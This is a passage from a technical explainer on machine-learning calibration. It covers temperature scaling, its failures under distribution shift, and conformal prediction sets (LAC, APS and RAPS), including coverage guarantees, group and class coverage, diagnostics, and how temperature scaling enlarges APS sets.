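It is unclear whether the models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages or whether the questions are harder for them. Even in English, the AUROC was only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the questions. The test also used translated multiple-choice questions, and Grimbly chose each cut-off knowing the answers, so a real service might do worse than 7.6%.

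### One temperature for every input

A single T can correct a model that is overconfident everywhere or underconfident everywhere. It can't do both at once. Suppose a two-label filter gives 100 answers at 0.95, of which 85 are right, and 100 at 0.60, of which 70 are right. The first group needs a higher temperature and the second a lower one. The best compromise is a T of about 1.56, which changes the confidences as follows:

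| | Before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Second group | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.077, but the second group's confidence is further from its accuracy than before. The confident group mostly determines the fitted T because its logits are larger, so changing T affects its loss more.

Temperature scaling leaves some probabilities unchanged. If a two-label model gives both labels 0.5, they stay at 0.5 at every temperature, even if the same label is correct in 80% of those cases. Platt scaling can correct this because it also adds a constant to the scaled logit. On the two-label image tasks in *CalArena*, Platt scaling of the logits reduced the Brier score by 0.034, and temperature scaling reduced it by 0.028.

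The lack of such a constant can also distort totals. Suppose a two-label program gives each of 1,000 scans a 0.05 probability of being malignant, which implies 50 malignant scans. At T = 2, each probability rises to 0.187 and the implied total rises to 187. The fit does not require the total to match the number of malignant scans in the holdout set, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing the temperature can have unexpected effects on the labels' overall shares.

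Several methods relax the restriction to one T. Ensemble temperature scaling, the best method on ImageNet in *CalArena*, averages the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all labels, using weights chosen on the holdout set. Other methods use a small neural network to choose a temperature for each input, so they can treat an unusual scan differently from a routine one even when the logits are the same.

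The V-ECE estimator applies temperature scaling, then fits decision trees to the errors that remain. Berta and colleagues found that it detected more calibration error than the standard recalibration methods did, so the errors left after scaling with a single temperature are partly predictable from the model's own output.

### When the data change after fitting

The temperature T corrects the degree of overconfidence in the holdout set. It stays fixed after fitting, so it will no longer be right if the cases become harder.

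An outdated T may still be better than no scaling if the model was overconfident from the start. The spam filter's T of 2.12 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.80. If a new kind of spam reduces the filter's accuracy to 65%, it is overconfident by 0.15, compared with 0.30 without scaling.

Temperature scaling can make an underconfident model's confidence less accurate on some inputs. Suppose a two-label classifier has a confidence of 0.80 on clear photographs and is right 90% of the time. The best T for these photographs is 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.90. On blurred photographs, the classifier has a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time. Scaling with the same T raises that accurate confidence to 0.85, which is 0.10 too high.

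Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern when they fitted T on clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on corrupted copies at five levels of severity. For EVA, one of the underconfident networks, scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at level four and by 0.034 at level five. Corruption usually reduces accuracy more than confidence, and EVA's initial underconfidence had partly offset this shift toward overconfidence until scaling removed it.

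Natural changes in the data had similar effects. One test used newer photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and a harder one used photographs that an older network had misclassified. Scaling made EVA's calibration worse even on the newer photographs. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on the newer photographs but not on the harder ones. It improved the calibration of two older networks, ResNet and a vision transformer, on both tests.

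In other cases an outdated temperature makes almost no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers after fitting T on clear-sky images. Scaling improved calibration on clear images, but under heavy cloud the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. Abstaining on low-confidence predictions didn't solve the problem either, because many errors had high confidence. The networks' internal representations shifted measurably under cloud, so a system might be able to detect the change even when its confidence doesn't reflect it.

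Using a separate temperature for each input does not protect against distribution shift if the method learned to choose it from data collected before the shift. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), in networks that classify items partly by their links to one another, methods that learn a temperature for each item fail after a shift in the same way as ordinary temperature scaling.

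Preparing for dataset shift in advance can improve calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and photographs from other places. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, in this case pictures of textures, to the holdout set. This worked with every recalibration method they tried, including temperature scaling, but it often made calibration worse on unshifted data, presumably because it lowers confidence overall.

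Some newer methods are designed specifically for calibration under shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that they were not necessarily much better than simpler ones. Averaging several models helped in every setting, and the best way to do it was to recalibrate each model before averaging, without the unrelated images.

A hospital can sometimes adjust the fit without new labels. If it starts to see more elderly patients, it can give their scans more weight when it fits T on the old holdout set. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, sets out two conditions for this. The link between inputs and labels must be the same as before, and the old data must include every kind of case in the new data. A new scanner could break both conditions, because its images may look unlike any in the holdout set.

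Otherwise, someone has to label new cases and fit T again. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) refitted T for classifiers that detect signs of depression, anxiety and stress in social media posts, using 625 labelled posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter. Retraining the models on labelled posts from the new platform did much more to restore their ability to tell the conditions apart. Changing T cannot improve that ability because it leaves every answer the same. The study recommends refitting T only when retraining would take too much computation.

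## How prediction sets reach a chosen coverage

Suppose a hospital will accept a short list of possible diagnoses for each scan, as long as the right one is on the list 90% of the time. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this. The hospital only needs a cutoff that the right diagnosis's probability exceeds in about 90% of scans, so that it can list every diagnosis above the cutoff. Conformal prediction finds this cutoff from a holdout set. It works with any classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged.

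### From holdout scores to a set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Run the finished model on n labelled holdout cases, and give each case a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output. The simplest score is one minus the probability of the true label.
2. Choose a miss rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
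4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and return all the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 holdout scans and a miss rate of 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.83, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.17. A scan with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for healthy, benign and malignant gets the set {healthy}. A scan with 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets {healthy, benign}, and one with 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 gets all three labels.

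With eight holdout scans, the position would be 9, which is past the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite, and every set contains every label. A miss rate of 0.1 therefore requires at least nine holdout cases before the sets can exclude any label, and a miss rate of 0.01 requires at least 99.

### Why the coverage holds for any model

The proof uses ranks. The 99 holdout scores and the score of the new scan's true label make 100 scores. The last one is not yet known, but if the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

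The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest holdout score or, equivalently, when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. This has probability 90/100. For other values of n and α, rounding up can only raise coverage, so coverage is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise coverage further but can't lower it.

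The argument holds regardless of the model's accuracy or what the scores mean, but it requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which cards can come next.

Training cases and new cases are not exchangeable, because the network has already fitted the training cases. A threshold based on the training cases would be too low, and the prediction sets would omit the correct label too often.

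Setting cases aside leaves fewer for training, which matters when labels are scarce. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, also use a form of cross-validation that uses every case for training in some rounds and for scoring in another. This method has a weaker guarantee. With a target miss rate of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum coverage is slightly less than 80%, although coverage in their experiments was typically 90% or more.

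### Three ways to score a label

The choice of score doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, but it does affect the size of the sets and which cases they miss. Three scores are common for classifiers:

- LAC score = 1 − probability of the label
- APS score = total probability of the labels ranked above it + u × probability of the label
- RAPS score = APS score + λ × (rank of the label − k), with the last term counted only for ranks beyond k

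The first, LAC, is the score in the example above. The name stands for "least ambiguous classifier". *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves that if the model's probabilities are right, thresholding them gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage. Each label added to a set adds one to its size, but the coverage gained equals the label's probability. Including the most probable labels first, whichever cases they belong to, therefore reaches 90% coverage with the fewest labels.

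LAC keeps its sets small by covering hard cases less often than easy ones. Suppose half the scans are clear, with true probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and half are blurred, with 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. LAC reaches 90% coverage by including every label with a probability of at least 0.30. Clear scans get one label and 98% coverage, while blurred scans get two labels and 82% coverage. Romano and colleagues point out more generally that using the same probability threshold for easy and hard cases can make coverage uneven, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

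Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add labels, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a threshold. If the probabilities were right, the threshold for 90% coverage would be 0.90. Since they usually aren't, the threshold is chosen using the holdout set. A threshold of 0.93, for instance, means that the labels' stated probabilities must total at least 93% to achieve 90% coverage.

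The u in the formula is a random number between 0 and 1, which the program draws once for each case. It is needed because each added label raises coverage by that label's full probability. On a blurred scan, two labels give 82% coverage and three give 100%, so reaching exactly 90% requires including the third label only some of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, the third label is included when 0.82 + 0.18u is at most 0.90, which happens about 44% of the time. Clear and blurred scans then both have 90% coverage, and the average set has 1.68 labels, compared with 1.5 for LAC.

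Random sets have drawbacks. Two identical scans can get different sets, and in this example about 8% of clear scans get an empty set, even though their top label is almost certainly right. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that always returns at least one label, which raises coverage somewhat.

LAC can also return an empty set when no label reaches the threshold. This is most likely when the classes are easy to tell apart and the chosen coverage is low, but it can also happen when an input fits none of the known labels. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either filling empty sets with the top answer or lowering the thresholds until no set is empty.

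Another problem with APS is that its sets can become very large when there are many labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, point out that the order of the labels far down a list of 1,000 is mostly due to chance. If the true label is in that tail for 5% of the holdout images, sets with 95% coverage have to include many labels from it. Their regularized version, RAPS, adds a penalty of λ to a label's score for every place beyond rank k. With k = 5 and λ = 0.01, the label in 55th place has 0.5 added to its score, so the set rarely includes it.

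They compared the methods on ImageNet, using 20,000 images as the holdout set and another 20,000 for testing. Coverage was 90% in every case below, but the average number of labels per set varied greatly:

| Network | Accuracy | Nearly equal-sized sets | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
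| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

The third column shows results for a crude method that gives every image the same number of top labels, to within one. APS did much worse than this method, and RAPS did a little better.

(Anyone implementing APS or RAPS from these two papers should note that the printed algorithms take the k-th largest holdout score as the threshold, where they mean the k-th smallest. With 99 holdout cases, following them literally would give coverage of about 10%.)

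### Checking coverage on a test set

Checking coverage only requires counting the test cases whose prediction set contains the true label, so it avoids the binning problems of ECE. With 2,000 test cases and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.007.

A measured coverage of 86% can be consistent with a guarantee of 90%, because the guarantee is an average over holdout sets as well as over new cases. A hospital has only one holdout set, which may contain unusually many easy scans, and these lower the threshold and therefore the coverage. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage varies between holdout sets according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, as long as the cases are independent and no scores are tied. This distribution has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Around 6% of holdout sets lead to coverage below 85%,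 and the hospital can't tell from its holdout set whether it has one of these.

More holdout cases reduce this variation. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. Someone with only 99 cases can raise the threshold instead. Using the 95th smallest score rather than the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of holdout sets, but it makes the prediction sets larger.

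To check their code, developers can pool the holdout and test cases, split them at random many times, and average the coverage over the splits. They only need to compute the scores once. Angelopoulos and Bates derive how much this average should differ from its target by chance. For a single split with 99 holdout cases and 2,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 0.031, nearly all of it due to the small holdout set. If the average over 100 independent splits were 0.87, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. Repeated splits of one dataset overlap, so in practice the comparison is approximate.

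### Full coverage from useless sets

A program could reach exactly 90% coverage while ignoring the scans, by returning all the labels 90% of the time and no labels the other 10%. Its sets would contain 2.7 labels on average if there were three possible labels, and 900 if there were 1,000. It resembles the constant forecaster, which has a calibration error of zero but gives every case the same forecast.

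The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds even if the scores are random noise. In that case, Angelopoulos and Bates note, the sets are random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Reporting 90% coverage therefore doesn't show whether the model is good. Readers also need the average set size, and preferably the whole distribution of sizes, because a mix of many empty sets and many very large ones can have the same average as sets that all have two or three labels.

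A smaller average set size isn't always better, however. In the example with clear and blurred scans, LAC had the smaller sets because it gave blurred scans less coverage.

### Groups and labels that fall short

Sets can also reach the chosen average coverage while failing for an entire group. If 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children, sets that always contain the right label for adults and never for children have 90% coverage. When each patient's group is known in advance, running the procedure separately for each group, with its own holdout cases and threshold, fixes this because the rank argument then applies within each group.

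Coverage can also fall short for particular true labels. If 5% of scans are malignant, sets that never include "malignant" can still have 95% coverage. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) used a target of 90% on ImageNet. The average coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for photographs of flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

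Class-wise conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each label, based on the holdout cases that truly have that label. A new scan's true label is unknown, so the program compares each label's probability with that label's threshold. Suppose the minimum probabilities for inclusion are 0.40 for "healthy", 0.15 for "benign" and 0.03 for "malignant". A scan with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 gets the set {healthy, malignant}, which leaves out the second most probable label but includes the third. At least 90% of malignant scans will then have "malignant" in their sets, again on average over holdout sets.

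This works well with three labels and plenty of scans, but with 1,000 labels there may be only a few holdout cases for each. At a miss rate of 0.1, any label with fewer than nine holdout cases goes into every set. A label with ten cases has a threshold, but a very uncertain one. Ding and colleagues calculate that its actual coverage has about an 11% chance of being below 80%. If all 1,000 labels had ten holdout cases each, about 107 of them would be expected to have coverage below 80%.

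One compromise is to share thresholds between similar labels. This method uses part of the holdout set to describe each label's distribution of scores, groups labels with similar distributions, and then fits one threshold per group on the remaining cases. Labels too rare to group get the single threshold used for all labels in the standard method. The coverage guarantee applies to each group, so an individual label can still fall short if its scores differ from those of its group. On four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, this method usually came closer to the target coverage for individual labels than either a single threshold or a separate one for each label.

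### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

A patient might reasonably want 90% coverage for scans exactly like their own. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, and it would rule out the problem with children's scans. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data.

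Their results concern numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, where the sets are intervals and would have to be infinitely long on average. The argument for labels is similar. A scan is so detailed that the holdout set almost certainly doesn't contain an identical one. Unless we assume that similar scans tend to have similar labels, the holdout cases give no information about this scan's label. It could be malignant even if every scan resembling it was healthy. A method that guarantees 90% coverage whatever the truth is must therefore include each label at least 90% of the time. The all-or-nothing program does this, so it has conditional coverage too.

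Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. One way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall. The sets then miss at most 1% of all patients, and even if those patients were all in one group of 10%, that group would still have 90% coverage. But sets with 99% coverage can be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this one, at least for numerical predictions.

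Researchers can specify the groups that matter instead of seeking a coverage guarantee for arbitrary groups. Current methods guarantee coverage for chosen groups, for each label, or for a chosen family of weightings of the inputs; *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several of these methods. Each extra group increases the amount of data needed.

Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* that, with d separate groups and n holdout cases, the average gap between each group's coverage and the target can't shrink faster than √(d/n), apart from a constant factor. This is because each group has only n/d cases. Keeping the gap the same for 100 groups as for one therefore takes about 100 times as many cases.

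They also prove a limit for calibration. When a model has d different confidences, the error in any estimate of its calibration error can't shrink faster than d^(1/4)/√n, where n is the number of cases. Going from one confidence to 100 then takes only about ten times as many cases for the same accuracy. This doesn't mean that calibration is easier overall, because building sets is a different task from measuring an existing model. The limit does show that coverage is easy to check mainly because people ask for a single average. If they want coverage to hold in many groups, they run into the same shortage of data as with calibration, and with no limit on the number of groups or confidences, both tasks become impossible.

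Conditional coverage may not be the right aim for images. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the label of a photograph, such as "dog", isn't a matter of chance. A set for that photograph either contains "dog" or doesn't, so its coverage is 100% or zero unless the program makes random choices. A perfect classifier could reach exactly 90% for every photograph only by returning an empty set one time in ten, which is undesirable. Coverage by label, by known group or by set size is easier to interpret for images.

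### Looking for uneven coverage

Checking by set size needs no list of groups. If every input had 90% coverage, so would the inputs with one label in their sets, those with two, and so on. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this check to ResNet-152 on 20,000 ImageNet images. In the table below, k is 5 and the first column is plain APS, which is the same as RAPS with no penalty:

| Labels in the set | λ = 0 (APS) | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
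|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 88% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 or 3 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 91% | no sets |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 86% | no sets |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% | 90% | no sets | no sets |
| Average set size | 11.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

APS gives hard images too much coverage and easy ones slightly too little. The heaviest penalty does the opposite. It reduces the average set from 11.2 labels to 2.5, but 6,051 of the 20,000 images get sets of four to six labels, and only 83% of those sets contain the correct label. Someone comparing only average coverage and average size would choose the heaviest penalty.

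The size-stratified coverage violation is the largest gap in each column between coverage and the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues also used it to choose λ, tuning on separate data to minimize the violation. For ResNet-152, it fell from 0.070 with APS to 0.041 with RAPS. The first row of the table combines singletons with empty sets, which never contain the true label, so it doesn't give the error rate among singletons.

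A large gap in this check shows that coverage is uneven, but coverage can also be uneven when the gap is small. For example, if all the sets have the same size, the check measures only average coverage.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose a more general test called the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). They mark each test case 1 if its set contains the true label and 0 if it doesn't, then train a second classifier to predict these marks from the inputs. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better than always answering 0.9. If a classifier does better, coverage is too high or too low for some inputs.

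The simplest version, L1-ERT, scores cases as the V-ECE estimator of calibration error does, but uses the 0.9 target in place of the model's confidence. The average score estimates the typical distance between an input's coverage and the target. In the example of adults and children, the correct verdicts are "above the target" for adults and "below" for children. These give a score of 0.1 on each adult and 0.9 on each child, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

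As with V-ECE, the second classifier's mistakes can only lower the expected result. A positive value well beyond chance is therefore good evidence that coverage is uneven. A value near zero could mean that coverage is even or that the classifier was too weak to detect the unevenness.

They compared it with older checks on simulated data with eight input features, only one of which mattered. One set of intervals had uneven coverage and the other had exactly 90% everywhere. With 1,500 test cases, L1-ERT was 0.091 for the first set and −0.005 for the second. A check that clusters the inputs into groups and averages the gaps gave 0.016 and 0.014, too close to distinguish the two sets. Another check, based on the slice of the data with the worst coverage, gave 74% for the first set and 79% for the second, where the shortfall was due to chance. The check by set size didn't detect the uneven coverage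 because all the intervals in the first set had the same length.

The quality of the second classifier matters a good deal. On four real tabular datasets, the grouping method recovered on average 38% of the highest L1-ERT that any method found, while a fast tree-based classifier recovered 68%. Images or text would need a network to summarize them first.

Results on images don't clearly support the usual case for APS. Braun and colleagues compared a LAC-type score with a non-randomized APS-type score on four sets of small images. By L1-ERT, the LAC-type score had more even coverage on all four, with 0.007 on CIFAR-100 against 0.041 for the APS-type score. But a version of ERT that weights extreme failures more heavily reversed the order on CIFAR-100, giving 0.409 for the LAC-type score and 0.191 for the APS-type score. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the LAC-type score producing more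 empty sets, which have zero coverage. The choice between the scores therefore depends partly on how much harm an empty set does, which may be little if the system treats it as a request for human help.

ERT doesn't detect useless sets either. The all-or-nothing program has an ERT of zero because its coin tosses don't depend on the inputs. In the regression benchmarks of Braun and colleagues, methods with more even coverage often had larger sets, so it makes sense to report ERT and set size together.

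### When new cases differ from the holdout set

The rank argument fails if new cases come from a different source. Suppose the hospital keeps the threshold of 0.83 but buys a new scanner. Coverage is now the share of new scans whose true labels score 0.83 or less, which could be any value. It will probably fall below 90% if the new scans are harder to classify, but it may rise if they are easier, and the sets will then be larger than necessary.

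A change in the mix of cases alone can change coverage. LAC covered 98% of clear scans and 82% of blurred ones, an average of 90% with equal numbers of each. If 80% of scans are blurred, coverage drops to about 85%. APS covered 90% of both kinds, so its coverage would stay the same. Equal coverage therefore protects against changes in the mix, at least among the kinds of case that are covered equally.

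The simplest remedy is a new holdout set. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs on which ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. They used 5,000 of the new photographs as the holdout set and left the network unchanged. Coverage was again 90%, but the average RAPS set grew from 2.11 labels to 5.69 because the network was less accurate on the new photographs.

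If new labels aren't available, the hospital can sometimes reweight the old cases, under the same conditions as when it refits a temperature. When blurred scans go from 50% to 80% of the total, each blurred holdout scan gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each clear one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small correction for the new case. This restores the coverage guarantee if the weights are correct. The hospital can find the weights by counting cases if the change is in ages or scanner types, but it has to estimate them for a subtle change in image quality, and errors in the estimate can move coverage away from 90%.

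Uneven weights also make coverage more variable, because the threshold depends mostly on the heavily weighted cases. Here, coverage with 1,000 old scans would vary about as much as with 735 equally weighted ones. That equivalent number would be much smaller if the new mix consisted mainly of scans that were rare in the old one.

When the data change gradually, recent cases can get more weight than old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower limit on coverage in this situation:

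coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the weight on holdout case i, and εᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions that holdout case i and the new case came from. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If it is 0.02 for every holdout case, coverage is at least about 86%. If it is 0.45, the guaranteed coverage is close to zero. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is small when the distribution drifts slowly, or when it changed suddenly but long enough ago for many newer cases to have accumulated.

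Nobody knows these distances in practice, so the formula is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using only the most recent cases, or multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. With the second option, even a very long record is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted cases, and coverage would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

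The rank argument can also help detect unusual inputs. The hospital scores how unusual each holdout scan looks, without using its label, and flags any new scan whose score is above the threshold for α = 0.01. On average, at most 1% of ordinary scans will trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of truly unusual scans that the test catches, which depends on how well the score separates them from ordinary scans.

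Labelling a sample of recent cases is a more reliable way to detect a drop in coverage than monitoring set size. A network that assigns low confidence to its predictions on unfamiliar scans will produce larger sets, but one that assigns high confidence to wrong predictions will keep producing small sets while coverage falls. With 100 new labels, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points, so a drop from 90% to 80% would usually be noticeable, but a drop to 87% would not.

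## What temperature scaling does to prediction sets

Mattei and Loureiro note that other uncertainty methods often use temperature scaling. In conformal prediction, for example, many researchers scale the logits before they build prediction sets, on the assumption that better probabilities give better sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this when they compared APS with RAPS. Conformal prediction reaches its target coverage without scaling, but scaling could change the sets' size and how evenly they cover different cases.

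### Same coverage, larger sets

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested the assumption on six networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each of 100 random splits of the images, they fitted T on a tenth of the images, used another tenth to find the threshold for 90% coverage, and evaluated the sets on the rest. They chose the T with the lowest ECE, though minimising log-loss gave similar values. Every fitted T was above 1, so all six networks were overconfident.

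The table shows the average number of labels per set before and after scaling, for five of the networks:

| Network and dataset | T | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 |
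| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90% throughout. LAC sets barely changed, but APS and RAPS sets grew for every network. The growth was small on CIFAR-10, where the networks are about 95% accurate and the top label alone is nearly always enough. The amount of growth is uncertain for DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, where APS sets grew by 0.2 to 1.7 labels depending on the size of the holdout set.

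The change in the averages comes from many images rather than a few extreme ones. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, scaling enlarged the prediction sets for about a third of the images and left the set size unchanged for about half. The remaining sets shrank, but by much less than the enlarged sets grew.

These results may also partly explain why APS performed poorly in the comparison by Angelopoulos and colleagues. In that comparison, APS sets for ResNet-152 averaged 10.4 labels after temperature scaling, close to the 11.1 that Dabah and Tirer found with scaling and well above their 6.34 without it.

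The larger sets did make coverage more even across classes. Dabah and Tirer took the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from the 90% target, in either direction, and averaged their distances from it. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, scaling reduced this gap from 12.6 to 9.0 points with APS and from 11.7 to 7.9 with RAPS. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the APS gap fell from 16.0 to 13.8 points. With LAC, the gap did not change consistently.

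Some of each gap is sampling noise. With about 80 CIFAR-100 test images per class, even if every class had a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage of the five classes furthest from 90% would be off by about 8 points on average. Scaling therefore brought the APS gap close to the lowest that could be expected in this test.

### Why softer probabilities enlarge APS sets

A temperature above 1 moves probability from the top label to the many unlikely ones. APS adds up probabilities from the top, so it would need more labels to reach the same threshold. But conformal prediction recalculates the threshold from the softened holdout scores. Dabah and Tirer prove that softening lowers the APS score of every label except the last-ranked one, unless the probabilities were equal to begin with. The threshold therefore falls too. The sets grow only if scores on typical images fall further than scores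 on the hard images that determine the threshold.

Suppose there are ten labels. An easy image has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 for its top two labels, and the other eight share the remaining 0.05 equally. A hard image has probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.10 for its top four labels and 0.01 for each of the other six, and its true label is the fourth most likely. Suppose also that the hard image determines the threshold at both temperatures, and that the random number u in the APS score is 1, so a label's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it.

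| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (from the hard image) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Easy image, score of first label | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Easy image, score of second label | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Easy image, score of fourth label | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Easy image, score of fifth label | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Labels in the easy image's set | 1 | 4 |

The threshold falls by 0.18, but the score of the easy image's top label falls by 0.37, so three more labels fit in its prediction set. The hard image gets four labels with or without temperature scaling.

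LAC compares each label's probability with a threshold instead of adding up the tail. If the hard image also determines the LAC threshold, temperature scaling raises the lowest probability that gets a label into the set from 0.10 to 0.127. The probability of the easy image's second label rises from 0.05 to 0.124, which is too low to get in, so the set still has one label. With only two possible labels, temperature scaling keeps all the scores in the same order, so LAC sets don't change.

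### Lower ECE, larger sets

*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* by Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) extends the test to other ways of improving calibration. The experiments used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with a 90% target and 20 repetitions. Three of these methods rescale the logits after training. A Bayesian method accounts for uncertainty in the network's weights. Label smoothing trains the network on softened labels, and mixup trains it on blends of two images.

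| Method | ECE | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.79% | 4.91 | 2.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.62% | 6.69 | 3.58 |
| Platt scaling | 3.81% | 7.75 | 3.72 |
| Vector scaling | 4.06% | 7.35 | 3.85 |
| Bayesian method | 4.30% | 7.55 | 6.46 |
| Label smoothing | 4.39% | 11.9 | 9.50 |
| Mixup | 2.96% | 12.5 | 10.2 |

Coverage was 90% in every row and accuracy was 77 or 78%. All six methods lowered ECE and enlarged the sets, and a developer who picked the method with the lowest ECE would get the largest sets. But ECE doesn't determine set size, since temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than label smoothing, with sets little more than half as large.

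On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 3.69% to 2.24%, while the average APS set grew from 9.06 to 12.1 labels. LAC showed no clear pattern, as in Dabah and Tirer's experiments.

In the first version of *Does Confidence Calibration Help Conformal Prediction?* (2024), Xi and colleagues reported a few cases where vector scaling made APS sets smaller. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the average set size fell from 14.13 labels to 12.9, but coverage also fell, from 90% to 88%. Lower coverage allows smaller sets, so this isn't a real exception.

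That version also reported that overconfident models often give compact sets. Xi and colleagues tested this by changing T directly. When they lowered T from 1.3 to 0.5 for VGG16, an older ImageNet network, its average APS set shrank from about 20 labels to about five. They present a theorem to explain this, but it shows only that an upper limit on the average size falls as T falls, so the average itself could still rise.

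### When the fitted temperature is below 1

Recalibrating an underconfident network has the opposite effect on its sets. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) adapted three pretrained networks to recognise seven kinds of event, such as floods and traffic collisions, in frames from drone videos. Each of the 50 random splits had only 386 training images, 261 holdout images and 112 test images.

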